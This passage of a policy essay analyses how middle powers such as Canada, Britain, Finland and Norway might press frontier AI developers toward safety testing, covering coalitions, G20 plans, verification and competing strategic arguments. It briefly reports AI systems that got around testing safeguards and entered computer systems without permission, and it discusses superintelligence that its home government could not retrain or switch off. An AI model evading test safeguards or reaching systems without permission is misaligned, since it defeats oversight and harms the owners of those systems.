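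The developer in this example would save only €30 million by splitting the group of governments, so it wouldn't pay much to do so. But it may not have to pay anything, because a company that already intends to build a data centre somewhere in Europe can offer it to whichever government is most accommodating. Such offers tempt governments, as France and India showed when they courted investment around their summits without attaching safety conditions.

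A home government can also make enforcement less likely by retaliating. To protect the developer from a group of three governments, it would have to cut the chance of enforcement from 30% to below 12.5%. It could do this by threatening the members one at a time, as the United States did when it got Canada to drop its tax on technology companies. EU members have some protection because the EU negotiates trade as a bloc, but Canada, Kenya and Singapore would have no such protection if they adopted a rule together.

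Finally, the formula includes the company's losses but not the countries'. If closing all three markets cost the developer €900 million in profit but cost French, German and Japanese hospitals, banks and factories €3 billion in lost work, the developer might reasonably doubt that the governments would do it. When a country's economy relies more on a model, the developer earns more there, but the threat becomes harder to believe. The US export-control order of June 2026 also showed that a home government can take a model away before its allies have decided anything.

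### The coalition proposed at Evian

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Evian on 17 June, five days after that order. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC about the closed meeting (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing. Canada supported the coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment.

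A coalition led by the United States would be very different from the group in the example above. Developers would face one set of rules instead of many and would know which government to lobby. An ally could get early information about new models and perhaps a more secure supply of them. But the members would have little power over the leader. If the US government cut off foreigners' access again, Canada or Italy could complain inside the coalition, but this would be only slightly better than complaining from outside.

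Amodei supported American leadership even though his company had just lost its two best models to an American order. One possible reason is that rules agreed with allies would be more predictable than sudden orders. Anthropic would also find it far easier to comply with American standards adopted abroad than with separate demands from the EU, South Korea and India.

Altman's forum might have been more useful to a host government, depending on who could test which models. The existing network of institutes already compares methods, so a forum would add most if developers gave it unreleased models to test. There is no sign that Altman offered this.

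### Canada's plan for another supplier

Earlier in June, Canada had said it wanted to cooperate in a different way, by helping middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight) develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Chan reported that after the export-control order, Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

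The Canadian company Cohere, which had bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, stood to gain from this. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Chan that he wanted to extend the company's partnerships from Canada and Germany to the whole G7, so that customers would own their models and data and use computers in their own countries. The European Commission published plans for home-grown technology that month. In the Netherlands, Klos and Dassen proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026) that parliament ask the government to help lead a European effort on computing power, research and talent for frontier models. They reasoned that the supply of a strategic technology must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions.

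An alternative supplier could strengthen a host's position even if its models were somewhat worse than the best. If a hospital in Toronto could switch to a Cohere model within a week, Canada would lose less by closing its market to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have more reason to take the threat seriously, which would raise p in the example.

A joint project would be difficult because Canadian and European developers are far behind American ones in both models and computing power. It would need many billions of euros and agreement on where to put the data centres, since every member would want to host them. It would take years to affect a negotiation with OpenAI or Google.

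A successful project would also create another frontier developer, whose models would need testing for the same dangerous abilities. As its home government, Canada would have much more power over that developer than over OpenAI, but would also have an interest in its commercial success. Mistral's failure to publish the framework it promised in Seoul suggests that a middle power doesn't always hold its own companies to a high standard.

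### The call for mandatory testing

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on frontier models. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, including Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries.

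The leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
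2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain thresholds of capability.

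The first request uses the word "mandatory" but creates no legal duty, because the leaders addressed it to companies, and a company can't legally bind itself by writing a protocol. None of the signatories promised to keep an untested model off its market. The third request could matter much more in the long run, because the Seoul pledge and the Paris Call both lack common thresholds, but the leaders asked the UN only to "explore" it.

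No signatory is the home government of a leading frontier developer. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Of the 19 countries in the G20, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were on the launch list.

The list is stronger than it first appears because it includes eight EU members and the European Commission, which can already demand access to models and fine developers. Canada, Singapore and Kenya could give the appeal some force by copying the European duties into their own laws, so that developers would face the same rules across a larger market. Australia has come closest so far, announcing plans in November for a regulator and compulsory outside testing.

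Other governments accepted much less. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway all supported mandatory testing in September, then signed the Paris Call in November, in which companies support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The two positions are compatible, since a government can accept a weak promise while asking for a stronger one. Governments wrote the September text without needing any company's agreement, but in Paris they also wanted signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the softer wording was probably one of the concessions needed to get them.

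### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States after the leaders' meeting in Miami in December 2026. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and work towards common global principles and standards. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), he was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. This may be why Britain had not joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal that week, since a broker may not want to take a position that the United States has refused.

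The British government confirmed the aim on 30 November. It wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and has proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
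- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help those that signed the September appeal but have no testers of their own.

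Burnham set out the plan to a committee of the UK Parliament on the same day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by an MP who questioned him, includes a transcript. Burnham read from a letter in which the institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He said he had spoken to companies including Anthropic, and that people at some of the leading companies had told him governments needed to intervene. He also suggested independent experts might work inside the companies.

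Liam Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. This matters for the third guardrail. An expert inside a company can see far more than one who tests a finished model from London, but the public learns little if the company can remove the expert's findings. A G20 standard would be much stronger if it specified who may redact a report and why.

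The G20 has a great advantage over the September appeal in that both the United States and China are members, but it works by consensus, so either can block a text. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, for the think tank Chatham House, sees the presidency as a chance for Britain to lead but thinks it needs both countries' support. In early September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios and several AI executives urged the G20 not to regulate AI (TechRadar, *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*). If Burnham's account is right, some companies seem to have become more worried since then, but asking for intervention in a private call is easier than accepting a rule.

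The British hope to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when he chaired the G20 after the financial crisis and brought rich countries together on financial regulation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, makes this comparison and also describes disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Brown's task was easier in at least one respect, because banks had already failed in the United States and Europe and the American government wanted tighter rules for its own reasons. Each government could then apply what it had agreed to the banks it supervised. Britain will depend on the US government to apply any rules it negotiates for OpenAI, unless other countries make compliance a condition of selling in their markets.

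Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, although MPs want stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a quarrel with Washington before the G20 talks begin. But in the meantime a company could refuse a British request without breaking any British AI law, and if the talks failed, Britain would have lost a year it could have spent writing one.

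### Leicht's case against trying to steer development

Many of these efforts assume that countries without leading AI developers can together influence how those developers work. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this hope was always doubtful and has become untenable. He wrote before the events of summer 2026, and addressed AI safety campaigners more than governments.

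Leicht's first premise is that a rule a company can meet only by changing how it trains its models is in effect a rule on development, regardless of its legal classification. The EU can write such a rule, and he considers the safety chapter of its Code of Practice a very effective tool. But he expects any developer that finds the rule too burdensome to enlist the US government, and he doubts that the EU would then enforce it.

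Leicht also thinks the best time for such rules has passed. They work when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly and companies build their compliance systems around them, so that the law is established before politicians fight over it. AI is now too prominent for this. The US government watches closely for foreign attempts to control its companies, and he sees no way it would let other countries dictate to it, through the UN or otherwise.

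He thinks trying anyway has drawbacks. A middle power has little leverage over the United States and may need what it has for trade or defence. If it uses that leverage to seek safer models for the whole world, its own citizens may ask what they got in return. American opponents of regulation can also dismiss safety measures as a European import.

Leicht would rather middle powers prepare for AI that others build. They could defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use it, and pay for technology that protects people from its dangers. They also need a plan for the loss of jobs and income to American companies. A country that can't tax OpenAI's profits may have no way to compensate the workers OpenAI's models replace.

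Much of what happened later in 2026 supports his view. The US government cut off allied customers in June and delayed British tests of new models in September. The Evian lunch placed no obligations on any company. No middle power is publicly known to have made a developer change a frontier training run.

The European Commission is reportedly preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is harder to reconcile with Leicht's argument. But he predicted that enforcement would fail once it became a real burden, and the Commission hasn't yet imposed one. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would properly test his prediction.

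His point about prominence also looks too simple, since publicity helped Australia's government get concessions from OpenAI. But those concessions didn't affect how OpenAI trains its models, so they don't refute his main claim.

A government also has less need than a small campaign group to choose between defence at home and influence abroad. The latest British budget provides another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A separate bill would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Britain is doing this while pursuing its G20 agreement. The AI Security Institute helps with both, because a test that helps hospitals know what to prepare for can also inform an international standard.

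### Securing access first

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, has published a more aggressive plan. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that this could leave other countries economically and militarily powerless, and that the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. It therefore recommends that allies help the United States, but only in return for continued access to the best models.

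In the first stage of the plan, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they can. They would let American companies build data centres in return for guaranteed access, use AI widely so that the companies would lose more by cutting them off, and perhaps buy large stakes in the companies. They would also develop relations with China. If the United States refused them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

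The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes overwhelmingly powerful anyway. Middle powers would demand that American developers build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought admits that this would be extremely hard to make binding, because the United States would have to be unable to retrain, switch off or replace the system, and outsiders would have to be able to check this.

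The events of June weaken the first part of the plan, in which Forethought assumes that foreign data centres and customers would help a company resist its own government. Anthropic obeyed the export-control order at once, even though doing so lost it sales worldwide, and running the models abroad would not have got round the order.

The threat to turn to China is believable in some areas, because Chinese open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones for many customers. It is much less believable when it involves chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it can hardly side with a government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes essential chip-making machines, signed the September appeal, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan weren't listed as signatories at its launch.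 Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal".

Forethought suggests that allies might eventually demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke a deal on access. It places this at a much later stage, when governments have understood how much is at stake. An American president seems very unlikely to agree, and an allied leader who proposed it now would probably cause their country to lose access to the models much sooner.

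The plan also leaves open what middle powers should ask for. A government that uses its leverage to obtain models for its army and industry may have little left when it asks for safety tests. Forethought does mention pressing for a slowdown, and it warns that bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. If so, a country that secures access first and raises safety later may have waited too long. It would do better to negotiate both in the same agreement, for instance by asking for a supply of models and the right to test them before release.

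### Niches, spare suppliers and crises

Work from Chatham House and Brookings offers more modest advice to middle powers, which is to specialise in something others need and avoid relying on one supplier. This requires much less unity than a boycott or a joint trade threat, because each country can start alone and cooperate later, when one country's chips, data or testers prove useful to another.

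The British institute's expertise is a good example of a niche, but it didn't protect Britain's access to new models when the White House objected. A niche gives a country influence over the companies that value it, but much less over the companies' home government when that government has other priorities.

Keeping several suppliers would have helped more in June. A company that could switch from Fable 5 to another American model, a Mistral model or a Chinese one was inconvenienced for three weeks, while one that had built everything around Fable 5 had a serious problem. Having several suppliers makes a country less vulnerable to sudden orders and makes a threat to exclude one developer easier to carry out. It doesn't by itself give any developer a reason to test more carefully.

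Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to major international change if governments prepared for it. They would need ready-made treaties and modular agreements that they could adopt quickly, along with "red lines" describing risks that nobody should accept.

The accidents of summer 2026 were a modest test of this idea. They made governments act, and the September appeal, the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Australian plan for a regulator all followed within five months of the Hugging Face break-in. But no treaty was ready for governments to adopt, and neither the appeal nor the Paris Call contained an agreed limit on dangerous abilities. Australia, acting alone, went from a public scandal to a plan for a law in seven weeks, about as long as joint action took to produce declarations. A worse accident might create more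 pressure, but governments would still have to write the limits under that pressure unless someone had already written them.

### Checking for rivals who distrust each other

Ha-Chi Tran has proposed that middle powers could act as trusted verifiers between rivals, a role that doesn't depend on coercion. If the United States and China agreed not to develop a certain kind of model, neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centres, but both might admit a team from a third country.

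Arms control offers a partial precedent. From 2007 Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how to build one. An AI verifier would similarly need to establish what a company had trained without revealing the company's secrets to its rivals. In November 2026 the two countries agreed to work together on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

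For this to work, the United States and China must want an agreement, and then find a third country that they consider competent and neutral enough. They seemed far from wanting an agreement in the summer, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described them as moving further apart. China has signed some of the summit declarations, but none of them gives anyone a right to inspect a model.

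The second condition is a particular problem for Britain. It has the most experienced testers of any host government, but it works closely with American intelligence agencies and excluded China from the second day of the Bletchley summit. Chinese officials would also have noticed that British tests of American models stopped when the White House asked. Singapore or Switzerland might be easier for China to accept, but neither has a comparable record of testing unreleased frontier models.

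A verifier could begin with something much smaller than a treaty. For example, Singapore's institute could ask one American and one Chinese developer to let it run the same safety test on a model from each before release, and publish both results on the same day. Each company would know that its rival had taken the same test. If both governments allowed this, they would have a first, limited reason to trust the institute with something more sensitive.
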